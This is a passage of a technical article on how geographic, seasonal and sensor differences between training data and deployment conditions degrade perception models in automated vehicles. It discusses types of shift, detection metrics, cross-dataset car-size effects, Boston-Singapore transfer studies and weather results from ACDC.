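# Geographic, seasonal and sensor shift between the data a perception model learns from and the conditions it works in

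## What changes between collecting data and using it

A perception model is the software in an automated vehicle that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, including where the lane runs, which objects are cars or pedestrians, and how far away they are. To train one, developers drive a vehicle with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, through certain places. People then label the objects in the recordings, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its output agrees with the labels. Customers use the model in other places, in other months and often on vehicles with other sensors, where it usually makes more mistakes. Researchers call the difference between training conditions and the conditions of use "distribution shift".

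KITTI, a public dataset of driving scenes, is a common starting point. Wang, Chen and colleagues note in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) that its scenes were all recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, by day and in clear weather, with one fixed set of sensors. Suppose a developer trains an object detector on KITTI and installs it on a different vehicle in Ithaca, New York, in January, with snow on the ground. In *Unsupervised Adaptation from Repeated Traversals for Autonomous Driving* (2023), You, Phoo and colleagues similarly applied a detector trained on KITTI to recordings from Ithaca and from Palo Alto, California.

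Much of the scene in front of the vehicle is now different. According to Wang and colleagues, the best-selling vehicle in the United States is the Ford F-series, a pickup about 5 metres long, while Germany's is the 4-metre Volkswagen Golf. Road signs and lane lines follow different rules. Snow hides the lines and the kerbs, and ploughs pile it into banks that narrow the road. The January sun is low, and dusk comes early, so more of the driving happens in the dark. White ground brightens the lower part of every daytime image.

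The sensor rig (the number, type, position, orientation and optics of the sensors on a vehicle) also changes. The camera may be mounted higher, have a different lens and produce images at a different resolution. For the same car at the same distance, a 32-beam lidar records fewer rows of points than KITTI's 64-beam lidar.

These changes occur together, and their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in real use, includes satellite images on which models' accuracy differed between world regions only when the test images also came from a different period than the training images. Testing the detector on snow in Karlsruhe and on dry roads in Ithaca therefore does not show how well it will work on snow in Ithaca.

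### Three kinds of shift

The source domain is the conditions (places, seasons, sensors) in which developers recorded the labelled training data. The target domain is the conditions in which customers will use the model. Wilson and Cook (2018), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, define "domain" more narrowly, as the kind of input and its distribution, and count a large change in class frequencies as a change of "task". Driving researchers sometimes use "domain" more broadly. Wang and colleagues, for example, include differences in car size in the gap between domains, although car size is part of the labels rather than the input. The broader sense suits vehicles better because moving to another country changes both the input and the labels.

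Write x for what the sensors deliver at one moment and y for the right answer, for instance the boxes around all the cars in view. Each domain then has a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting that input together with that answer. It factorises in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Under covariate shift, p(x) differs between source and target while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, fresh snow on a Karlsruhe street changes how a parked car looks, but not its class or the correct box around it. A single rule could in principle give the right answer in both domains. The model fails because its training data contained few or no inputs of the new kind.

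Label shift is a difference in p(y), the frequency of the classes or object types. For example, a detector trained where many people cycle may be used in a suburb where hardly anyone does. Under the strict definition, p(x | y) stays fixed, so a cyclist looks the same in both places. Label shift can still change the best answer for an ambiguous input. Suppose a cyclist and a motorcyclist are equally likely to appear as a certain blurred shape at 60 metres. If cyclists make up 80 per cent of riders, the shape has a 0.8 probability of being a cyclist. If they make up only 20 per cent, a motorcyclist is the better guess. Some methods rely on the absence of such a shift. You et al. limit the number of objects of each class that their method accepts per scene, based on the source data. They justify this on the condition that the two areas are not drastically different, as a city and barren land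 would be.

Conditional shift means that p(y | x) differs, so the same input has a different correct label. *WILDS* uses the term concept drift for a changed relationship between input and label. Yellow lane markings are a clear example. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the colours. Under its *Part 3 Markings* (2023), a yellow line along the road separates opposing traffic, marks the left edge of a divided highway or one-way street, or bounds a reversible lane or a shared left-turn lane. White lines separate traffic moving in the same direction and mark the right edge of the road.

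In Germany, road markings are in principle white under § 39(5) of the road traffic regulations, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. Yellow is only for temporary markings, which override the white ones. They are usually used at roadworks, according to the German road research report *Beanspruchung und Entfernbarkeit temporärer Fahrbahnmarkierung* (on the wear and removal of temporary markings). An American driver who sees a yellow line on the left of a two-way road expects oncoming traffic beyond it, while a German driver follows the yellow line and disregards the white one next to it.

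The difference in white lines may be the more dangerous one. Permanent German markings are white regardless of which way traffic moves on either side, so a broken white line on the left can have oncoming vehicles beyond it. Under the American rule, a broken white line separates lanes that run the same way. A model that has learned the American meaning could mistake the opposing lane for a free lane to move into.

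Whether a difference counts as conditional shift depends on what the input contains. If x includes the country, for example from satellite positioning, then an American white line and a German one are different inputs and the shift becomes a covariate shift. The model still needs labelled examples or a written rule for the new country. In testing, a developer can measure much of a covariate shift from unlabelled recordings from the target, because they are a sample of its p(x). They don't show its p(y | x), so the developer has to learn about a conditional shift from labels, the rulebook or the model's errors.

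A change of location, season or sensor usually causes more than one kind of shift. For example, a lidar records mainly the side of a car that faces it, so the detector has to infer the car's length. If cars in a new region are longer than those in the training data, the distribution of box sizes changes, which is label shift. The best box for the same few points is also longer, which is conditional shift.

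### How researchers score a model

A camera image is a grid of coloured pixels with no direct measurement of distance. A lidar point cloud is a list of points in space, each marking where a laser pulse hit a surface. The lidar records many points on a nearby car but only a handful on a distant one. From either input, a 3D detector produces a box for each object, defined by its centre, length, width, height and heading.

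Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover, and runs from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues count a car as correctly detected if the IoU is above 0.7. A detector that has learned from small cars might place its box correctly on a pickup but make the length 20 per cent too small and the width and height each 10 per cent too small. The predicted box lies inside the true one, so the IoU is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. The pickup counts as missed and the box as a false alarm, although the detector found the vehicle. In a bird's-eye view, which ignores height, the IoU is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the same box passes. Papers often report both scores, which can differ widely.

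Average precision (AP) measures how well a detector finds one class of object at one IoU threshold. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and accepting boxes with lower scores raises recall but usually lowers precision. AP averages precision over the range of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds, so mAP figures from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

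Precision also depends on how common the objects are. A detector that finds 90 of 100 pedestrians and raises 10 false alarms has a precision of 0.90. In a place with 20 pedestrians, the same detection rate and the same 10 false alarms give 18 correct boxes out of 28, a precision of 0.64. Label shift alone can therefore lower precision even when the detector handles each pedestrian as well as before.

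Other models assign a class such as road, pavement or person to every pixel, a task called semantic segmentation. For each class, the IoU is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the human labels assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the mean of these values over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as the road surface.

### Two ways of stating a drop

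Researchers measure a drop in accuracy against one of two baselines. One is the model's own score on held-out source data. The other is the score of a target-trained reference on the same target test set. This reference is a model of the same design trained on labelled target data, and papers often call it the oracle.

The two can give opposite impressions. Wang and colleagues trained the same lidar detector on two datasets of similar size. One was nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore in mixed weather and at various hours, with a single 32-beam lidar. The other was Lyft Level 5, recorded in Palo Alto on clear days, with three lidars of 40 or more beams each. The scores below are 3D AP for unobstructed cars within 30 metres, at an IoU of 0.7. The last two columns are differences calculated from these scores.

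| Trained on, then tested on | Own score on source | Score on target | Target-trained reference | Drop from own source score | Drop from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, then Lyft | 38.1 | 38.2 | 87.3 | −0.1 | 49.1 |
| Lyft, then nuScenes | 87.3 | 23.9 | 38.1 | 63.4 | 14.2 |

The detector trained on nuScenes scored no lower in Palo Alto than on its home data, but it scored 49 points below a detector trained locally. The Lyft detector scored 63 points lower on nuScenes than on its home data, but only 14 points below a detector trained on nuScenes. The nuScenes test is harder, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its sparser lidar is the reason.

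*WILDS* explains that comparing a model's score under new conditions with its score on data from the source conditions mixes the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty between the two test sets. Only a comparison on the same test data isolates the effect of the shift. In the paper's example of detecting wheat heads in field photographs, farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder for any model to tell apart.

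The target-trained reference requires many labels from the target, which a developer who moves to a new region lacks. Wilson and Cook cite about one and a half hours of human work for each real image in Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset for semantic segmentation. None of the datasets in *WILDS* held enough target data for a full reference, so where possible *WILDS* used models trained on a mixture of source and target data instead. For wheat heads, training on the mixture gave an accuracy of 63.3 per cent on the target, against 49.6 per cent for source data alone.

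An adapted detector can outperform the reference, even though the reference is called an oracle. You et al. intended theirs as an upper bound, but their adapted detector, which had no target labels, scored higher in some categories. Matching the reference also doesn't show that a detector is safe. A detector that equalled the nuScenes reference in the table would show no drop, yet its AP would be only 38.1.

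### From a drop to a safety claim

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed to operate, such as types of road, regions, weather and times of day. The concept comes from the car industry, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency extends it to any AI-based system, as Christensen, Köster and colleagues describe in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). They add that ODD descriptions often remain incomplete. Experts can give the range of a single condition fairly easily, but they find it much harder to specify in advance how conditions depend on one another, especially when weather is involved.

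A list of permitted conditions does not specify how often each one occurs. Every scene in KITTI fits an ODD of "roads in town and country, day or night, clear weather or snow", but the dataset covers only a small part of that ODD. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) therefore considers a careful description of the input frequencies, p(x), a key requirement when defining an ODD.

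An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Data sufficiency is the part that covers whether the training and test sets represent the ODD closely enough, and are large enough, to support the developer's claims about the model's performance.

The size of a dataset alone cannot settle that. Pai uses the example of a detector of No Entry signs for taxiing aircraft, and defines its error as an average over the joint distribution p(x, y). For the measured error to lie within ε of the true error, except with probability δ, the number of independent samples must be at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, this comes to 26,393. The formula has no term for place, season or sensor because it assumes that the samples come from a distribution representative of the conditions the model will work in. That many independent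 images from clear days in Karlsruhe would bound the error for those conditions, but not for snow in Ithaca. Successive frames of a video are not independent, so a recording would need far more than 26,393 frames to give the same bound.

A developer who wants to make the move in the opening example therefore needs to know how large the shift can be when the region, season or sensor rig changes, and what evidence can bound it before the vehicle drives there.

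## Driving in another city or country

Moving to another city changes the vehicles on the road, the road layout, the signs and markings, the buildings and the way people drive. Moving to another country can also change which side of the road people drive on.

Differences in building style, road surfaces, plants and sign design mostly change how a scene looks, which is covariate shift. The same road marking can also mean different things in different countries, as white and yellow lines do in Germany and the United States. Vehicle sizes vary with what people buy, which changes the boxes a detector should draw. Where traffic keeps left, as in Singapore, oncoming cars pass on the right, so the fronts of cars appear where training data from Boston mostly shows their rears.

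A single image shows little of how drivers behave, such as how closely they follow each other and when they give way. This behaviour affects the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, more than the perception model, because the planner has to predict what other road users will do. A vehicle can therefore fail in a new city even if its perception model works there.

### Cars that the detector found but sized wrongly

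Wang and colleagues believe they were the first to put the most widely used 3D driving datasets into one format and study them together. They trained the same detector separately on each of five datasets and tested each version on all five. Their main detector, PointRCNN, works directly on lidar points. It proposes boxes around points that may belong to an object, then refines the boxes.

| Dataset | Recorded in | Lidars | Training scenes used | Average labelled car: length × width × height (m) |
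|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | one 64-beam | 3,712 | 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | two 32-beam, stacked | 13,122 | 4.51 × 1.96 × 1.69 |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | one 32-beam | 11,040 | 4.64 × 1.96 × 1.73 |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | one 40- or 64-beam, two 40-beam | 12,599 | 4.73 × 1.91 × 1.71 |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | one 64-beam, four 200-beam | 12,000 | 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 |

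The next table gives 3D AP at an IoU of 0.7 for the easy cases, which are unobstructed cars within 30 metres. Each row is a training dataset and each column a test dataset. The diagonal gives the reference results, from models trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | **82.5** | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
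| Argoverse | 33.9 | **57.8** | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | **38.1** | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | **87.3** | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | **85.3** |

The largest drop is from KITTI to Waymo, where the German-trained detector scored 11.9 against 85.3 for the reference. The same detector did much better in bird's-eye view, which ignores height, scoring 45.2 against 90.1. Wang and colleagues suspect that a car's height is hard to estimate accurately.

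Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold on the KITTI test data to distinguish missed cars from cars whose boxes fit badly. The scores of the detectors trained on the other four datasets rose immediately. Below a threshold of about 0.4, they scored about as well as the detector trained on KITTI, which showed that they were finding the cars but drawing boxes that fit badly.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a detector that has learned from small German cars meets an American pickup 5.3 metres long, 2.0 wide and 1.9 high. It draws a box of 4.0 by 1.7 by 1.5 metres, with the right heading and entirely inside the truck. The IoU is then the volume of the box divided by that of the truck:

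IoU = (4.0 × 1.7 × 1.5) / (5.3 × 2.0 × 1.9) = 10.2 / 20.1 ≈ 0.51

The pickup counts as detected at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but as missed at 0.7. Correcting only the length of the predicted box would raise the IoU to 0.67, which is still below the stricter threshold. The same problem can occur with ordinary cars, since a box the size of KITTI's average car, placed inside a box the size of Waymo's average car, has an IoU of 0.53.

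The error also affects driving. If the box lines up with the rear of the truck, the side visible to the lidar, it ends 1.3 metres short of the front. A vehicle that overtakes and pulls in ahead of the truck then has that much less room than its perception model estimated.

### Correcting the sizes

To find out how much of the drop came from car size, Wang and colleagues gave each detected car its true dimensions without changing the box's centre or heading. The score for a detector trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1, and the score for the reverse rose from 13.1 to 78.2. This correction isn't a remedy, because it uses the labels of the test data.

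They then tried three corrections that a developer could apply in practice. Two of them use only the difference in average car size between the source and the target.

- Output correction adds this difference to the size of every box that the detector predicts, without any retraining.
- Statistical normalization changes the training data instead. It resizes every labelled car in the source by the difference, stretches or shrinks the lidar points inside the box to match, puts them back into the scene and continues training on the altered scenes.
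- Fine-tuning continues training on 10 labelled scenes from the target. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over five rounds.

| Transfer (3D AP, easy cases) | No change | True sizes | Output correction | Normalization | 10 labelled scenes | Target-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Waymo | 11.9 | 77.1 | 16.2 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| KITTI to Argoverse | 27.7 | 65.7 | 9.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
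| KITTI to nuScenes | 13.3 | 33.5 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Waymo to KITTI | 13.1 | 78.2 | 3.9 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 82.5 |
| Argoverse to KITTI | 33.9 | 59.2 | 5.7 | 46.1 | 49.7 | 82.5 |

Output correction often made detection worse. Larger cars produce larger clusters of points, so the detector's boxes are already partly adjusted towards the target sizes, and adding the full average size difference overshoots. Normalization avoids this because the detector relearns how the points relate to the box.

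Normalization requires only the average car size in the target location, which a developer can take from sales figures without labelling any scenes there. Wang and colleagues tested this with four years of sales data. The average car sold in the United States was 75 centimetres longer, 14 centimetres wider and 26 centimetres taller than the average car sold in Germany. Normalizing with these figures worked slightly less well than normalizing with averages from the datasets, but much better than making no correction.

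Fine-tuning on 10 scenes raised AP by over 20 points on average. With 20 labelled KITTI scenes, detectors first trained on Lyft and Waymo matched one trained from scratch on 500. But a detector trained on KITTI and fine-tuned on Waymo still scored 14 points below the reference for nearby cars, and for cars 50 to 70 metres away it scored 24.3 against the reference's 41.1.

Wang and colleagues conclude that car size is the dominant cause of the drop, but their figures support this better for the Waymo detector than for the Lyft detector. A fair comparison gives the reference true sizes too, which raises its score on KITTI to 84.6. The Waymo detector then trails by 6 points, down from 69, while the Lyft detector trails by 26, down from 43, so more than half of its gap remains. Some of that remainder may still come from size, because a box that is too short but has its rear end correctly placed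 at the bumper has its centre in the wrong place, and substituting the true size did not move the centre. The result covers only cars. Pedestrians differ less in size between the datasets, and Wang and colleagues expect normalization to help less with them.

### How much of the drop comes from the country

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* compares datasets that differ in their lidars, labelling rules and age as well as their locations. KITTI dates from 2011, and its training set is less than a third the size of the Waymo sample.

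Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo were all recorded in the United States. In the six possible transfers between them, the detector scored 12 to 45 points below the reference, with an average drop of 21. The average drop from KITTI, which was recorded in Germany, to the same three datasets was 46 points. The drop was therefore larger on average between countries, but changing datasets within the United States still lowered the score by nearly half as much. The drop from Argoverse to Waymo was 45 points, which is more than the 36 points from KITTI to Lyft.

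Different labelling rules explain part of the error when a detector is tested on a dataset from another place. Waymo labels every kind of vehicle as a car, so its averages for cars include trucks. Argoverse counts the Ford F-series as a car, but nuScenes counts some of these pickups as trucks. A detector trained on one rule makes errors under the other, even on the same street with the same lidar.

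The difference in car sizes between datasets may partly reflect how annotators label cars. KITTI and the other datasets differ by 78 centimetres in car length, close to the 75-centimetre difference in the sales figures. They differ by 37 centimetres in width, compared with 14 in the sales figures. The cars sold in the two countries therefore explain the difference in length well, but not the difference in width. One possible reason is that the sales data are more recent than KITTI and cover whole countries, as Wang and colleagues point out. Another is that annotators draw the sides of the box differently, for instance by including the mirrors.

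Differences in lidar data also affect how well a detector transfers. Wang and colleagues ran the same transfers with a second detector, PIXOR, which sorts the points into a regular grid. Trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, it scored 9.8 in bird's-eye view, against 51.9 for PointRCNN. When they resampled the points so that every scene held the same number, PIXOR's score rose to 28.6. From nuScenes to KITTI, the same step lowered its score from 40.4 to 14.5. Resampling thus changed the scores by 19 and 26 points, even though the countries and cars stayed the same.

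The 73-point drop from KITTI to Waymo therefore reflects the combined effect of changing country, lidar, labelling rules and decade. Isolating the effect of geography would require recordings from two countries, made with the same sensor rig and labelled by the same rules.

### Evidence from cameras

Car size can also mislead a camera model because the model may infer distance from how tall a familiar object appears in the image. An object of height H at distance D has an image height of h = f × H / D pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A model trained on cars 1.5 metres high will place a 1.9-metre pickup at 1.5/1.9 of its real distance, or about 32 metres away when it is actually 40. How much a model relies on this cue depends on its design and on what else is in view, such as the point where the wheels meet the road.

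*GeoNet* (2023) collected photographs from different parts of the world and tested models that name the scene or main object in a picture. It attributes the geographic shift partly to design, meaning how the same kind of thing looks in different places, and partly to context, meaning its surroundings. Neither adapting the models to unlabelled images from the target region nor pretraining them on very large image collections made them reliably robust to a change of geography. The photographs come from sharing sites such as Flickr, whose users are mostly American, so the collection leans towards the United States. *GeoNet* is useful background for driving, but it doesn't measure how well a model locates a pedestrian or the edge of a lane.

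Driving researchers now often use nuScenes to study the shift between cities. It covers Boston and Singapore with the same kind of lidar and one set of object categories, so sensor and labeling differences confuse the comparison much less than they do between datasets. Ordinary nuScenes scores are still a poor measure of performance in a new city, because the standard split puts scenes from both cities into training and testing. Researchers have to separate the cities themselves. *CityGen* (2026) does this with a benchmark in which models train on Singapore and are tested on detection, segmentation and planning in Boston.

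### From Boston to Singapore

Recent work on this pair of cities mostly tests end-to-end models, which use a single network to turn camera images into a planned path. The usual scores compare the plan with a recorded drive. L2 error is the distance in metres between the planned positions over the next three seconds and where the human driver went. The collision rate is the share of plans that would have hit another road user. Both are open-loop scores, meaning the vehicle never carries out the plan, so a small error cannot grow as it would on the road.

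In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, only on data from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. They also let the model adapt at test time by adjusting a small part of its parameters without labels.

| Tested in | L2 error before (m) | L2 error after (m) | Collision rate before (%) | Collision rate after (%) |
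|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Without adaptation, the L2 error in Singapore was about 1.7 to 2.2 times that in Boston. Adaptation closed between 10 and 36 per cent of the gap. An average for Singapore would hide differences between its districts. Queenstown and One-North had almost the same L2 error, but the collision rate in One-North was more than four times that in Queenstown.

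The collision rates should be treated with caution because collisions are rare. Fang and colleagues also looked separately at the Singapore scenes in which road users interact most, which make up less than 5 per cent of the test data. In these scenes, 1.15 per cent of the unadapted model's plans led to a collision on clean images, but only 0.51 per cent did with artificial fog and 0.19 per cent with altered brightness. Unstable rates from so few scenes are a more plausible explanation than fog making driving safer.

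The study uses Boston's own score as its baseline. *RoCA* (2025) fine-tunes the Boston model on labelled data from Singapore, which gives a reference closer to a model trained in the target city. Fine-tuning reduced SparseDrive's L2 error in Singapore from 0.90 to 0.54 metres and its collision rate from 0.17 to 0.11 per cent. When the Singapore model was fine-tuned for Boston, its error there fell from 1.01 to 0.67 metres. Most of the loss in these tests therefore comes from the move between cities rather than from one city being harder.

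A few labels helped less here than in the work on car sizes. Ordinary fine-tuning on a random 5 per cent of the Singapore training data reduced the L2 error only from 0.90 to 0.89 metres, and 15 per cent reduced it to 0.82. The collision rate was slightly higher than without any fine-tuning. For adaptation to Boston, 5 per cent already reduced the error from 1.01 to 0.77 metres. Learning to drive on the other side of the road may take many more examples than the few needed to correct a detector's estimate of average car size. *RoCA* obtained better results from the same shares of data with its own training method.

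### Perception errors and planning errors

An end-to-end score does not show which part of the system failed. If SparseDrive plans a bad path in Singapore, it may have located the other cars incorrectly, or it may have located them correctly but planned a path that suits Boston.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, studied planning without perception, using a simulator that gives each vehicle the positions of nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges. They trained a planner to imitate 3,200 recorded scenarios from Boston, then let it control a simulated vehicle in Singapore. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within nine seconds.

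The Boston planner succeeded in 42 per cent of the Singapore scenarios, although it never had to detect anything. It left the road in 36 per cent of all runs and collided in about 4 per cent (some runs did both), and it ran out of time in another 20 per cent. The planner evidently had more trouble with road layout than with other traffic.

In an example of the reverse transfer, a planner from Singapore kept to the left in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and one of its vehicles met another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end of the run, three of the four vehicles had collided and none had reached its goal. A better detector would not have prevented this. On a real road, the same crash could also result from a perception error, such as mistaking the opposing lane for a free one because of a white line. Investigators would need a record of the perception model's output to tell the two causes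 apart.

The 42 per cent success rate after the move from Boston should be compared with the 55 per cent achieved by a planner trained in the same way on 3,200 Singapore scenarios. The move thus accounts for a drop of about 13 percentage points, and most of the failures occur because the planner is weak even in the city where it was trained.

A map of the new city helped the planner more than the local recordings did. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues built a simulation of Singapore from its lane map, speed limits and traffic density. Many copies of the Boston planner practised driving among each other in the simulation, and were rewarded for reaching the goal and penalised for collisions and leaving the road. Success rose to between 87 and 94 per cent, depending on which stage of the training they chose. The share of runs that left the road fell from 36 to about 1 per cent. The same practice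 on a map of Boston helped much less in Singapore.

This result is encouraging only for the planner. A lane map contains no images or lidar points, so this kind of practice cannot teach a perception model what Singapore looks like. The team notes that its simulation leaves out perception and does not show that a vehicle is ready for the road. A developer who moves to a new city should therefore test the detector and the planner separately, for example by scoring the detector against local labels and running the planner with the true positions of all objects.

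### More places or more data

If a model loses accuracy in places missing from its training data, a developer might collect data from more cities instead of more data from one. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) tested this with a model that predicts how a traffic scene will develop. The model turns the first 30 steps of a scene into an internal code and predicts the code for the remaining 20 steps. Its "surprise" score is the squared error of that prediction. All test scenes came from Argoverse 2, were recorded in Miami and Austin, and were not in the training data.

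| Training data | Scenarios | Surprise on Argoverse 2 (lower is better) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan only | 63,000 | 0.273 | 3 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 63,000 | 0.228 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 only | 200,000 | 0.264 | 1 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 263,000 | 0.236 | 3 |

Training on the mixed data gave a surprise score 16.5 per cent lower than training on the same amount of nuPlan data alone. Jaiswal attributes this to diversity, but the mixed set also contained scenes from the test cities, and a model usually does better on a city it has trained on. The set was a random sample from a pool with about three Argoverse 2 scenes for every nuPlan scene, so roughly 48,000 of its 63,000 scenes should have come from Miami and Austin. The label "single geography" is also questionable for nuPlan, which covers Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore.

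Training on 200,000 scenes from Argoverse 2 alone gave worse results than training on the smaller mixture, even though the Argoverse 2 scenes matched the test data most closely. This is better evidence for diversity, but it comes from a single run, in which training became unstable after about 30 epochs (passes through the data). Jaiswal did not tune the learning rate for that run and advises against treating the result as robust.

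The score also doesn't directly measure what a perception developer needs to know. It measures each model's surprise in that model's own internal code, so a lower value may partly reflect a code with a smaller spread. The inputs were the recorded positions, speeds and headings of road users, not camera images or lidar points. A more direct test would train one detector on labelled scenes from a single city and another on the same number from several cities, all recorded with the same sensor rig, and then compare their AP in a city absent from both training sets.

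## Season and weather

A perception model can also lose accuracy in the city its training data came from, because the streets change over the year. These changes have different causes, though researchers often group them as "adverse conditions".

- Seasonal change is slow. Trees lose their leaves, the sun stays lower, people wear heavier clothes, and snow may lie on the road for weeks.
- Passing weather, such as rain, fog or falling snow, lasts from minutes to days.
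- Effects on the sensor include drops or ice on a lens, which blur the image, and lidar pulses that never return or that bounce off a raindrop.

The difference between season and weather matters when a developer plans recordings, because rain may come within days while bare trees may be months away. It also affects the remedy, since a heater can clear an iced lens but not a snow-covered road.

Most of these changes are covariate shift, but some remove information the model needs. When snow completely hides a lane line, more training on such images cannot make the line visible, so the model needs another clue to its position, such as roadside posts or a map.

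Most datasets test only part of the shift in season and weather. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains camera images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. Its snow images mix falling snow, which is weather, with snow on the ground, which is seasonal. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) simulates rural roads in summer and under three depths of snow, with falling snow added in some tests. *SPG* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies lidar recordings from rainy days, which combine weather with its effect on the sensor.

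The Seeing Through Fog dataset makes it easier to separate the causes because its 12,000 samples are labeled with weather, time of day and street condition, according to Ulm University's *Welcome to the DENSE datasets*. A researcher can therefore tell snowfall from a snow-covered street. Another 1,500 measurements come from a fog chamber. ACDC, SnowyLane and the rainy lidar recordings do not isolate the effects of bare trees, winter clothing, a low sun, or ice on a lens.

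### Fog, night, rain and snow in ACDC

Sakaridis and colleagues drove through Switzerland for several days, mostly in urban areas. They recorded each route in one adverse condition and again by day in clear weather, then matched the two recordings by GPS position, so each adverse image has a clear-weather daytime counterpart from roughly the same spot. The dataset has 4,006 labelled adverse images: 1,006 of night and 1,000 each of fog, rain and snow. No place appears in both the training and the test images.

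Where fog or darkness made part of an image unreadable, the annotators consulted its clear counterpart and the video to decide what was there. A model can therefore lose points for missing something that a person could not identify from the adverse image alone. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, more than twice the time that Wilson and Cook cite for Cityscapes.

Two choices by Sakaridis and colleagues limit what the scores mean. They kept only stretches where the condition was intense, so the images show thick fog and heavy rain rather than drizzle. They also mounted the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night and in clear weather. The glass changes the image slightly and keeps water off the lens.

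To find out which conditions resemble each other, they trained a separate copy of the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ on each condition and tested each copy on all four. Each row below is a test condition and each column a training set. The first column of scores is for the same network trained on clear-weather images from Cityscapes. Scores are mIoU in per cent, and bold marks the reference scores, where the network was trained on the test condition.

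| Tested on | Trained on clear images (Cityscapes) | Trained on fog | Trained on night | Trained on rain | Trained on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | **68.7** | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | **59.2** | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | **73.5** | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | **70.5** |

The clear-weather model's scores ranged from 23 points below the reference in fog to 34 below at night. Training transferred well between rain and snow. The model trained on snow lost 4 points in rain, and the model trained on rain lost 7 in snow and only 3.5 in fog. The three models trained on daytime data lost 13 to 21 points at night.

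Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that a model trained at night transfers to other conditions better than the reverse, because it scores higher in those conditions than the other models score at night. But night is harder for every model, including the one trained on it. Most of the asymmetry disappears when scores are measured against the reference for each test condition, with the night model losing 16 points on average in the other conditions and the other models losing 18 at night.

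Every model trained on ACDC also beat the Cityscapes model in conditions that were missing from its own training data. Training on daytime fog raised the score at night from 25.0 to 40.7. Some of that gain probably comes from learning the Swiss streets and the camera, so the Cityscapes model's lower scores are partly due to the change of dataset.

Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *LiDSeg* with four other networks, which they had first trained on synthetic fog, and got less favourable results. They describe the transfer between fog, rain and snow as strong, yet their models lost 11 to 22 points against the reference in these transfers. The loss was 19 to 21 points from rain to fog, which had been the easiest transfer for DeepLabv3+. Models trained on night images transferred worst, losing 22 to 26 points in other conditions, while the daytime models lost only 5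 to 12 points at night. The two studies used different test images as well as different networks, so their results are not directly comparable. Only snow to rain was among the easiest transfers in both. Developers should check on their own model before using a test in one condition in place of a test in another.

Training on all four conditions usually works better than training on one. For HRNet, another segmentation network, it raised the score by 2 to 6 points in each condition. But the combined set has four times as many images, so the gain may come from quantity as well as variety. Adding ACDC to the training data did not reduce accuracy in clear weather. HRNet scored 81.2 on Cityscapes after training on both datasets, compared with 80.4 after training on Cityscapes alone.

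DeepLabv3+ had its lowest scores for road and pavement in snow, which makes the two look alike. Its scores for people, riders and bicycles were lowest in fog, which Sakaridis and colleagues attribute to low contrast and the small size of distant objects.

### Detectors trained only in clear weather

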